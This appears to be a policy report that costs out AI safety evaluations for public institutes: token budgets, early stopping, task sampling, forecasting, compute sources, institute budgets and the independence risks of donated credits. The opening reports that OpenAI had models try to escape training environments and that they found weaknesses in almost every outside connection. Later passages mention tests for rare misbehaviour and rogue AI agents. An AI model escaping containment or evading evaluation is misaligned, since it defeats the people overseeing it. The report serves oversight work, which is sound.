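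Security work can cost much more, as the developers' efforts show. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. OpenAI instructed its most capable models to break out of its training environments, an effort that used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. At the 80 cents to $2.30 per million tokens paid in the two cyber runs discussed earlier, 200 billion tokens would cost an outside customer $160,000 to $460,000. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the environments to the outside. A public institute has fewer systems to protect and probably needs fewer tokens, but assuming that its own connections are safe without a similar search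 would be risky.

The effect of the delay is harder to quantify. If the cyber time horizon kept doubling every 40 to 91 days, it doubled between 0.7 and 1.6 times during the nine-week pause, so some of the postponed tests would have measured models that were no longer at the frontier.

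## Ways to make long tests cheaper

AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute can spend less by lowering the token budget, ending hopeless runs early, testing fewer tasks or agents, predicting the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, or sharing work with other institutes. Most of these methods can make a model look weaker than it is.

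### Choosing where to stop

In March 2026 AISI suggested choosing a token budget by plotting cost per success against the budget and finding its lowest point. If C(B) is the capability curve, A(B) is the average number of tokens per run when the limit is B, and each token costs c, then

cost per success = c × A(B) / C(B)

Raising the limit slightly adds cost only for the share of runs that haven't yet succeeded, 1 − C(B). Each extra success therefore costs c × (1 − C(B)) / C′(B), where C′(B) is the slope of the curve. Cost per success falls while the extra successes cost less than the average so far and rises once they cost more, which can happen while the curve is still climbing.

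Suppose, using invented numbers, that an institute runs an agent 100 times at $1 per million tokens. Each run ends when the agent succeeds or reaches the limit, and successes come on average halfway between one limit and the next.

| Token limit | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | $495 | $248 |
| 10 million | 12 | $960 | $80 |
| 20 million | 30 | $1,750 | $58 |
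| 50 million | 42 | $3,670 | $87 |
| 100 million | 50 | $6,370 | $127 |
| 200 million | 51 | $11,320 | $222 |

Cost per success is lowest at a budget of 20 million tokens, where the agent succeeds 30% of the time. At 100 million tokens, it succeeds 50% of the time. If the institute is willing to ignore the last percentage point of the success rate, 100 million is the minimum informative budget, and the test costs more than three times as much as at 20 million. The cheaper test would understate the success rate by about 20 percentage points, and the error could be larger for individual tasks. If the institute ran ten tasks ten times each, two tasks could account for all 20 successes that need between 20 million and 100 million tokens, and the cheaper test would suggest that the agent can't do either.

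AISI says that finding the lowest point can give the best capability estimate without overspending. That seems right for estimating what an attack would cost, but in this example stopping there would miss two-fifths of the successes. The tester also has to go past the lowest point to find it, so the saving comes only in later tests.

A minimum informative budget measured on last year's models may be too small for this year's. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets, while later ones generally kept improving as budgets grew. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, according to The Decoder, which should help it notice when an old limit has become too low.

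A curve can also look flat because there are too few runs. If doubling the budget would turn 3% of runs from failures into successes, ten runs would show no improvement about 74% of the time.

### Ending runs early

McFadyen and colleagues stopped an agent after it gave three equivalent answers in a row, which is a simple way to avoid paying for hopeless runs. When agents received no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks and 66% on the fifth, TerminalBench. The rule could stop an agent that was about to try something else, and the language model that compares the answers may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

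Limiting the number of answers would be riskier because the number agents need varies between tests. On FrontierMath, agents made 90% of their gain from repeated answers within three attempts, but on Humanity's Last Exam they needed 12 or 13.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) went further in *EarlyEval* and trained software to predict whether a run would succeed, because public benchmarks are costly to run. They took their cost figures from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard, in June 2026. The table shows the cost of running one agent once on every task.

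| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |
| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |

In one 45-step run, an agent made its only change to the source code at step 23, and the change was correct. It spent the remaining steps on further checks. An observer who knew the solution could have stopped the run right after the change, at about half the cost.

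EarlyEval is designed to recognise such moments automatically. Its two classifiers, one for success and one for failure, are sets of decision trees trained on other agents' completed runs of the same benchmark. After each step, they make a prediction from the agent's behaviour (such as repeated actions and failed tests), the text of its work and, where available, a correct solution. If either classifier's confidence reaches a set threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result. The classifiers take less than a millisecond per step, so they add almost no time to the run.

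Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 runs. For each agent, they trained the classifiers on the other agents and then tested them on that one. For TerminalBench, they also excluded from the training data every agent with the same model as the test agent, or every agent with the same scaffold.

| Test | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in success rate (points) |
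|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 |
| TerminalBench, model unseen | 0.90 | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 |
| TerminalBench, scaffold unseen | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 |

A lower threshold saves more steps but causes more mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.75 saved 63.4% of steps and raised the average error to 4.1 points. The behavioural signals mattered most. The correct solutions mattered little, which helps an institute whose tasks have no single right approach.

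### Would it stop a model that recovers late?

When the failure classifier stops a run that would have succeeded, the agent loses a success. On TerminalBench, for models it had not seen, the classifier stopped 19.3% of runs, and 10.6% of those would have succeeded, so agents lost successes in about 2% of all runs. The strongest agents often lost more. Using the failure classifier alone, EarlyEval understated the scores of three agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.2, 3.6 and 4.6 points. The top three models on Toolathlon also each lost more than the average.

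Shi and colleagues didn't test whether classifiers trained only on older agents work on newer ones, so the size of the problem is unknown. Suppose older agents recover from a certain series of errors 4% of the time, and a new model recovers 30% of the time. If 40% of the new model's runs contain such errors and the classifier stops all of those runs, the institute would expect the success rate to fall by 1.6 percentage points, but it would actually fall by 12. The Zero Energy results suggest how quickly a classifier can become outdated. Every run by GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so a classifier trained only on those runs would have learned to predict failure every time, just before newer models began to succeed in almost every run.

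An institute that stops runs early could check whether a new model would have recovered by letting a random tenth of the stopped runs continue. If the model would have recovered in 30 of 100 stopped runs, ten continued runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one recovery. Continuing them would use only about a tenth of the compute saved by stopping early.

Early stopping has other limits for government work. The classifiers need many completed runs on the same tasks, which a new exercise doesn't have. The evidence also comes from short tasks. SWE-bench Verified costs less than $2 per task at the prices above, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. In a behaviour test, the institute would miss anything the agent would have done after the stopping point. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for developing agents and full runs for published scores.

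Another method forecasts how many tokens a run will use. In a replay of recorded runs, *TokenCast* (2026) used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget to complete the same number of runs. Such forecasts could help an institute divide a budget between runs, but an agent can complete a run without succeeding.

### Testing fewer tasks and agents

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) studied how cheaply a software team could choose an agent. Using existing results from seven benchmarks, it compared methods that could obtain only some of those results, with budgets of 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the cost of running everything.

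Successive halving did best overall. It spends about the same amount on every agent, drops the lower-scoring half and repeats with the rest. With 16 agents and $400 per round, each agent would get $25 in the first round, and the last two would get $200 each in the fourth.

Running all 34 leaderboard entries on 48 SWE-bench tasks would have cost about $5,400. Successive halving needed $354, or 6.55% of that, to pick an acceptable agent 80% of the time. An agent was acceptable if it met the price limit and its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the best agent within the limit.

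This is a lenient standard with only 48 tasks. The test that Srinivasan and Menzies used considers only the tasks on which two agents get different results. If all the differences favour the same agent, five give a p-value of about 6% and six give about 3%, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. An agent that cost $34 was statistically indistinguishable from the $171 leader even though it scored 14.6 points lower.

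The chosen agents were usually better than the standard required. At 25% of the full cost, successive halving chose an agent that scored on average only 1.4 points below the best affordable one, but it found the best one only 60.5% of the time. These results are for a tester who knows each run's cost in advance. When the tester didn't know the costs, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks.

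For an institute, the most promising use of successive halving is choosing a scaffold before an expensive test. But an agent that spends a lot on each task completes fewer tasks for the same money, so successive halving may drop it before it produces any result. This is especially likely to happen to a scaffold that does well because it uses many tokens.

Some sampling methods choose tasks that agents solve 30–70% of the time, because these distinguish best between agents. On SWE-bench, tasks with lower success rates cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for this middle group. Testing only the middle group underestimated the cost of the full benchmark by 20.4%, even with perfect knowledge of which tasks belonged to it. It would also leave out the hardest tasks, where a new ability is most likely to appear first, which is a greater danger for a security institute than underestimating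 the cost.

A random sample avoids this bias but is less precise. Testing a random half of AISI's 71 short cyber tasks would roughly halve the cost. But if a model could solve half of the full set, the estimate could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction. A task that only the newest model can solve would have about a 50% chance of being left out.

### Repeating runs only where needed

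AISI points out that some combinations of model and task give a precise estimate after a few runs, while others need many more. Its optstop tool therefore stops repeating runs for each combination once its estimate is precise.

Suppose an institute has 30 tasks and plans ten runs on each. If the agent always succeeds on ten tasks, always fails on ten and has mixed results on the rest, stopping a task when its first four results are identical would reduce the total from 300 runs to about 180. But an agent with a true success rate of 10% on a task would fail the first four runs 66% of the time. The institute would then record the task as impossible for the agent, so it should set a much higher minimum number of failures if it is looking for rare successes.

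Stopping after a genuine success is safer, because more runs can't undo it. If AISI had only wanted to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra could take over Zero Energy, it could have stopped after the first run and saved about $1,850. But if the institute also wants a success rate, stopping at the first success and dividing one by the number of runs gives an estimate that is too high on average. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 26% of the time on average.

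### Forecasting expensive results

AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs. The simplest method extends the capability curve by assuming that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points.

The invented agent in the first table shows how unreliable this extrapolation is. Its success rate rose by 10 points between 5 million and 10 million tokens, and extending that trend gives a forecast of 45% at 100 million, close to the actual 50%. It rose by 18 points between 10 million and 20 million, and extending that trend gives 72%, so testing with the larger budget would have produced a worse forecast.

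Real agents can slow down in a similar way. In *When Agents Slow Down*, agents slowed down at different budgets on different benchmarks, so a tester could not easily have allowed for it. Extending the early part of such a curve would overestimate the final result. Forecasts can also be too low. One based on 10-million-token runs of The Last Ones might have been zero at every budget.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested methods for forecasting the scores of agents that do automated research. No method that used only the first 5–20% of a single run did better than assuming that the agent's best score would stay the same. These scores tend to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and the language models making forecasts often predicted gains that didn't happen. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and settings made its forecast errors 27% larger.

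EarlyEval's better results are consistent with this, because its classifiers use the agent's actions to stop only the runs they can predict with high confidence, roughly a third on SWE-bench Verified. Zhao and colleagues asked for a forecast of every run.

Forecasts from several runs of the same task were more useful. Given the first 20% of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the median final score with about a third less error than assuming no change (95% confidence interval 7% to 55%), but a simple statistical method did equally well. It was better at ranking tasks by how much agents would still improve, with a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.54 for the best method that didn't use a language model.

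An institute could use such a ranking to decide which tasks deserve a larger budget. It would still have to run the tasks, because a forecast of the median result gives little information about the best run, which may matter most for security.

Forecasting may also save GPU-hours when researchers train models. In a test on groups of pretraining runs with different settings, GPT-5.6 Sol used the first 20% of each run to choose one run per group to finish. Its choices came close to the best final result. Matching them by continuing the runs that were leading at that point took more compute, and Sol's method used 33.5% less in one collection of runs and 42.6% less in the other. Its forecasts gave no such advantage for fine-tuning, which is probably more common in institutes than pretraining.

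### Sharing between institutes

Institutes can save money by sharing costs and data, without shortening any runs. The earlier estimate for building Zero Energy was about $217,000, so three institutes that split the cost would pay about $72,000 each. They could also share measurements of how long people take to complete long tasks, which are expensive to collect.

Much of the software is already public, including AISI's Inspect, which McFadyen and colleagues used for their scaffold and for compaction. In June 2026, AISI released an Engineering Playbook and published more of the software behind its evaluations. It also announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute in May and a joint statement with Germany on AI safety and security in June.

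Institutes can pool runs as well. A behaviour test that needs 299 runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 per run, but four institutes could each do about 75 runs for $12,600. They would all need to use the same model version, scaffold, instructions and token budget, and count tokens the same way. Using Inspect doesn't guarantee this, because each institute can choose its own settings. Pooled transcripts could also provide the training data that early-stopping classifiers need.

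The main risk of sharing tasks is that every institute repeats the same mistake. If other institutes had copied Zero Energy with its configuration error, their agents would also have started too far inside the network, and the agreement between their results would have been misleading. Sharing tasks widely also makes solutions more likely to leak into training data, which would make later models look more capable than they are.

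Some duplication is therefore worth paying for. AISI and Irregular each used their own private tasks to study larger budgets, which makes their shared result more convincing than if both had used the same tasks. The joint assessment by AISI and CAISI shows that government bodies can also combine their work on a particular set of models.

### Routine monitoring and maximum ability

Small budgets, random samples of tasks and adaptive repeats suit routine monitoring, where an institute wants to follow trends and find models that need a closer look. Early stopping can also work if the institute lets some runs continue that it would otherwise stop. However, the errors these methods introduce have to stay similar from one model to the next, and a low budget or an outdated classifier may reduce newer models' scores more than older models' scores.

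When a decision depends on the most a model can do, an institute should not stop at the point where the cost per success is lowest, end runs because they look hopeless, leave out hard tasks or rely on an extrapolated curve. Any of these could cause it to miss the one success that would change the decision. Caching, sharing tasks and stopping after a verified success don't have this problem.

Institutes can combine the two kinds of test. If a cheap test costs $4,000 and a full one $40,000, running the full test on 12 models would cost $480,000. Running the cheap test on all 12 and the full test on only three would cost $168,000. The cheap test's success rate shouldn't be the only basis for choosing those three, because it may be zero for a model that could succeed with more tokens. A model should also get the full test if its curve is still rising at the limit, or if it completes more steps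 of a long exercise than earlier models did.

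## Where government institutes get compute, and how much they have

Public institutes get compute in four ways, each suited to different research. They can pay a developer's list price to use its models, accept free access or credits from developers, apply for time on a public supercomputer, or run secure machines of their own.

| Source | Unit | Research it can support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
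| Buying model use | Tokens | Capability, behaviour and elicitation studies of released models | The institute gets only the version on sale |
| Access or credits from developers | Tokens | The same studies, sometimes on unreleased models or without safeguards | The developer has to agree |
| Public supercomputers | GPU-hours | Training, altering, examining and running open-weight models | No closed models |
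| An institute's own machines | GPU-hours | The same work on sensitive material, and hosting simulated networks | Fixed capacity and the cost of security |

### Bought and donated model use

An institute that pays the list price can, like any other customer, test any model on sale, compare competing companies' models and choose its own token budget. But it gets the public version of the model, including filters that may stop a cyber or biology test halfway through. It can't buy a model before release, or see reasoning that the developer hides from customers.

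Developers can choose to grant this kind of access. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), states in its annual report and accounts for 2025–26 that the institute has secured access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026).

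Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US government's CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). The Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website the same month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

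Credits are separate from access. A developer that donates credits lets the institute use its models up to a certain value without paying, but this doesn't by itself give the institute an unreleased model or switch off any filters. An institute could also have early access to a model and still have to pay for every token. When a government announces a partnership with a developer, it is therefore worth checking whether the developer has promised credits or access.

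### Time on public supercomputers

The UK's public supercomputers, which the government pays for and many researchers share, belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR). AIRR is free for scientists, public sector organisations, start-ups and small firms. In February 2026 it consisted of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a January 2026 press release, DSIT (2026) said the government had committed over £1 billion to expanding AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

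Researchers apply for a fixed number of GPU-hours. The *AIRR compute opportunity* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for projects lasting 6 or 12 months. The largest award would run about 160 GPUs continuously for a year. Awards included no money, so projects needed other funding for staff. A smaller UKRI scheme offers 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI or Zenith, another AIRR machine, for use within three months.

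Even the smaller award, 10,000 GPU-hours, is large compared with some long-horizon projects. The ten-week study in which an agent designed neural networks used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The invented behaviour study described earlier used 432, so the award would be enough to run it 23 times.

Public bodies could apply to the larger scheme, but its listed priorities, which included medical research, nuclear fusion and engineering biology, did not include AI safety. A safety project would have had to fit under another heading, such as AI-driven research. Applications had closed by late September 2026, according to *AI open access call*. Schemes with application rounds and fixed periods of use suit planned studies better than tests of new models, because an institute may receive a new model at short notice.

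The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared access to computing and data. As of January 2026, a bill to establish it permanently in law had been in committee since March 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

### Why a supercomputer can't run a closed model

An institute can't run a closed model on a public supercomputer because the developer keeps the weights private. A computer produces each token by combining the weights with the text so far, so it must have the weights in memory, however many processors it has.

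The developer could supply a copy of the weights, but it has strong reasons not to put them on a machine that hundreds of outside researchers use. Anyone who stole the copy could run the model without safeguards, and the developer could not withdraw it. The developer would also have to supply the software that runs the model efficiently. It would be safer for the developer to invite a few of the institute's researchers to work on its own machines, but the institute would then depend on the developer for the equipment as well as the model.

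A supercomputer can still do part of the work in a test of a closed model, such as running the agent's experiments or training a program that reviews transcripts.

### How far open-weight models can stand in

An institute can run an open-weight model on any suitable machine, but whether that model could replace a closed one in a test depends partly on how far behind it is. AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The effect of that lag depends on how fast closed models are improving. If their time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind has a horizon about 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. At the faster recent rates, a doubling every 40 to 91 days, the horizon would be 2.5 to 40 times shorter.

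An open-weight model is therefore a poor substitute for a closed one when a government wants to know the most that current AI can do. It is also a poor substitute when an institute wants to measure how often a particular closed model misbehaves. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently in AISI's simulation, although both come from OpenAI, so an institute can't learn much about either by testing another company's model.

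Open-weight models are much more useful for studying how models and safeguards work. Researchers who want to know whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, or whether a model's activations show that it has recognised a test, can learn a good deal from a model that is months out of date. Their findings may not apply to newer closed models. Open-weight models also need testing in their own right because criminals can download them. If the lag AISI estimated persists, an ability that appears in a closed model today will be in open-weight models within four to seven months.

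Running a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte of memory for the weights alone, which is more than ten 96-gigabyte processors can hold. If an institute used 16 of these processors, an award of 10,000 GPU-hours would last 625 hours, or 26 days. That is enough for 40 consecutive runs of 15.4 hours, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. If the processors could handle 20 runs at once without slowing down, the award would cover 800 runs, more than the 299 needed for a good chance of finding behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

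### An institute's own machines

An institute's own secure machines are ones it owns or rents and nobody else uses. They need not be powerful to test a closed model, because the model runs elsewhere while they host the simulated network, run the agent's commands and store the transcripts. To run or fine-tune an open-weight model, the institute also needs GPUs.

The main advantage of owning compute is control over sensitive material. An institute that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to show a private cyber exercise or a set of dangerous biology questions to an outside company. It can also start work as soon as a new model appears, without applying for computing time. With a closed model, the test material goes to the developer's machines regardless of what hardware the institute owns.

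An institute that owns its processors pays for them even when they are idle. Sixteen processors provide about 140,000 GPU-hours a year, and if the institute uses only a fifth of those hours, each one costs five times as much as it would at full use. Demand for testing is uneven because developers decide when to release models. Owning a few machines for sensitive work and using public or rented processors for the rest may therefore be cheaper than buying enough machines for the busiest week. Controlling the hardware also doesn't make a test safe, as AISI's July 2026 incident showed.

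### What AISI has to spend

Figures for an institute's total budget are much easier to find than figures for its compute. An opinion piece in Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models. The piece also mentions £240 million that the government gave AISI in 2025, which probably overlaps with the annual budget.

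The £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT's annual report includes it in the department's research and development budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The £66 million may refer to a different year, or the department may have divided the money unevenly.

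Comparisons with the US body are roughly consistent with a figure of this size. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That implies about £60 million for AISI, assuming $1.33 to the pound. Transformer gives a ratio of almost six, which implies no more than £45 million.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists its purposes as testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards, but gives no period or share for compute. Spread over the three financial years that remain in the settlement after 2026–27, the extra money would be £40 million a year and would bring AISI's annual funding to about £100 million. Spread over four years, it would bring annual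 funding to about £90 million. Three years is plausible because the Treasury gave that period for the AI Economics Institute's money in the same announcement, but this is a guess.

The department's financial tables don't show how much AISI spends on compute. The annual report's breakdown of spending by main area has no separate entry for AISI. The department's memorandum on its supplementary budget for 2025–26 puts AI in the same line as broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (DSIT, 2026). That line includes £108.4 million of day-to-day spending and £238.3 million of capital spending, which together are about five times AISI's budget.

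Capital spending figures wouldn't show how much goes to compute either, because the department counts both research and development and digital infrastructure as capital. AISI's £240 million is in the research and development budget, so its researchers' salaries and the tokens they use may both appear as capital spending.

A £66 million budget would leave AISI roughly £56 million at most for compute after paying 100 technical staff, who cost $13 million, or about £10 million, at the $130,000 a year assumed earlier. AISI probably spends far less than that on compute, because the remaining money also has to pay for other staff, grants to outside researchers, contractors, offices and security.

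The £1 billion expansion of AIRR is funded separately and is about four times AISI's four-year settlement, but it pays for machines that AISI would share with the rest of British science. The expansion will also take time to produce any GPU-hours. The department's AI group spent £21.3 million less than planned in 2025–26 because of a supercomputer project.

The same Budget funded other security bodies, some of which will probably also pay to use AI models. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will look for cyber weaknesses in infrastructure, received £70 million. A new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, received £40 million, according to Professional Security (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, puts the total for AI security at over £415 million, so AISI's £120 million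 is less than a third of it. techUK had asked the government to increase AISI's funding.

### What the US body has to spend

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill in Congress would raise this to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the centre would need.

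Much of any increase may go to staff. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, supported more resources at a House hearing in July 2026, saying it was hard to recruit experts who could earn far more in the private sector. AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, according to Transformer. If the centre employs 30 people at $130,000 each, they cost $3.9 million a year, which leaves $6.1 million for everything else.

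The table compares the two budgets with the cost of tests described earlier. It takes AISI's budget as £66 million, or about $88 million.

| Test | Cost | Share of US budget | Share of AISI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 runs on Zero Energy | $2,000 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 299 runs, to find behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs | $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| One model on all of MirrorCode, at $2,600 per run | $234,000 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
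| 9,400 runs, to detect a fall in misbehaviour from 1% to 0.5% | $1.6 million | 16% | 1.8% |

The US centre and AISI could each easily afford a dozen long runs. The US centre would struggle to pay for precise measurements of rare behaviour, since a single comparison would take about a quarter of its budget after salaries. AISI could pay for several such comparisons a year, although each would compete with its other research for funding.

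### Donated compute

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and support from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, Anthropic and several charities, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By March 2026 it was distributing up to £27 million, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

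The fund offers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services has promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU-hour, £5 million would buy 2.5 million GPU-hours, less than two of the largest awards on Isambard-AI combined. The grants and credits are for researchers who apply to the fund, so they don't increase the compute available for AISI's own tests.

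OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a much larger donation, up to £200 million in model credits, to the new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government has promised the lab £100 million. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. It will also partner with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences.

The credits are nominally worth up to £200 million, three times AISI's annual budget, but they are worth less than the same amount in cash. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* reports that they are for use on the companies' own models, so the lab can't use them to pay a biologist, buy a laboratory instrument or rent a processor. If the lab has a use for only £50 million worth of tokens before the credits expire, the other £150 million is worth nothing to it.

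The donation also costs the companies less than £200 million if their list prices are above the cost of running the models. It is still a reasonable deal for the government, since the lab would otherwise have to pay the list price or negotiate a discount. But it would be misleading to add the credits to the £100 million and announce a £300 million laboratory.

### Credits and independence

An institute that relies on compute credits from a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the company never makes a threat. If the institute has planned two years of tests around donated credits, its managers know that the company can decline to renew them, and they may choose less awkward questions. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they can't examine the results of tests that nobody ran.

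Credits can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose an institute has free credits from one developer but pays for another's models. It may give the first developer's models 50 million tokens per run and the second's only 2.5 million. Because a larger budget can greatly lengthen a model's measured time horizon, the donor's models could look much more dangerous than its competitor's, even if both were equally capable. That would harm the donor's reputation and mislead the government about where the risk lies.

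The best defence of credits is that they add little to the power developers already have. A company that wants to stop a test of an unreleased model can withhold the model, whoever pays for the tokens. Paying the list price doesn't keep the test secret from the company either, because its machines still process every request. An institute that refuses credits also has to give public money to the company it is testing. Taxpayers could reasonably object to that, especially if the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

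Other regulators take money from the firms they oversee. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, is funded by fees from the financial companies it regulates. But those fees are compulsory, so a bank that dislikes a ruling can't stop paying, whereas model credits are voluntary. A fixed levy on AI developers, which an institute could spend on any company's models, would still make the industry pay but remove most of the conflict of interest.

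AISI depends on developers for early access, yet it published unflattering findings about the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. This is good evidence that relying on developers for access hasn't stopped the institute from reporting problems. It is weaker evidence about the effect of credits, because AISI has a substantial public budget and could pay for most of these tests itself.

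The best measure of an institute's dependence is probably how easily it could do without the donation. AISI could easily replace $50,000 in credits. For the US centre, replacing $1.6 million would mean giving up other work. The Biosecurity Lab couldn't replace its credits even if it spent its entire £100 million on tokens. That may not matter much while the lab uses the models to find pathogens, but it would matter a great deal if the government also asked the lab to judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models help people make biological weapons. In that case, it would be sensible to give the job to AISI or set aside cash for those tests.

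The terms of a compute donation matter as much as its size. A donor with the right to approve publications has far more influence than one that gives credits with a fixed expiry date and no other conditions. An approval right can restrict even an evaluator that pays for its own tokens, so approval rights and funding need separate scrutiny. Publishing the terms would let outsiders check who can see the results, who can delay them, and whether the evaluator can spend the credits on tests the donors dislike.

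Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Officials at the centre have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Some critics fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

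## How to calculate a compute budget

Whoever pays for the tokens, an institute has to estimate how many it will need. For tests of closed models, the main calculation is

cost of model use = models × tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

The full budget adds grading, test environments, security, staff and a reserve.

Suppose an institute tests 4 models on 40 tasks, runs each model ten times per task, and pays 80 cents per million tokens. That makes 1,600 runs. At 100 million tokens per run, each run costs $80 and the whole test costs $128,000. At 1 billion tokens per run, the test costs $1.28 million. To have a good chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the institute needs about 300 runs per task, which raises the cost of the 1-billion-token test to $38.4 million.

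Doubling any term doubles the cost, but some terms vary much more than others. An institute might test three models or eight, on 30 tasks or 80, but tokens per run range from 2.5 million in AISI's long-running cyber series to the 10 billion that MirrorCode allows, a 4,000-fold difference. When AISI limited runs to 50 million tokens, each run was cheap and the expense came from the number of tasks and repeats, whereas at 1 billion tokens each run is expensive too.

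An institute can avoid most of the $38.4 million. It needs 300 runs on every task only if it wants to detect rare behaviour on each task separately. To find out whether a model misbehaves in 1% of runs across the whole set, it can spread 300 runs per model over the 40 tasks, with seven or eight on each. For four models, that makes 1,200 runs, which cost $960,000 at 1 billion tokens each. The cheaper design is less reliable, because runs on the same task tend to give similar results and the institute could easily miss behaviour that occurs on only one task.

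The tokens-per-run term should be the average an agent uses, which is below the limit if some runs succeed early. In the earlier invented example of 100 runs, the average was about 64 million tokens with a limit of 100 million. Budgeting for the limit is still safer when testing a new model, because nobody knows in advance how many of its runs will end early.

### Checking the price

The price of 80 cents comes from a single run, Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt at The Last Ones. One run is a weak basis for a budget, so the figure needs checking against list prices.

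In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) arrived at a very different figure, pricing a 100-million-token attempt by Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. He probably applied the model's output price to every token, although nearly all of an agent's tokens are input and most of those are cached.

According to *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Claude Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that Opus 4.6 output cost $25 per million tokens. A 100-million-token run might consist of 98 million cached input tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens. If cached input cost 50 cents per million tokens and new input $5, as in the earlier example, the run would cost $49 + $5 + $25 = $79. Other mixtures could give the same total, but an institute should expect to pay about $80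 if caching works almost all the time.

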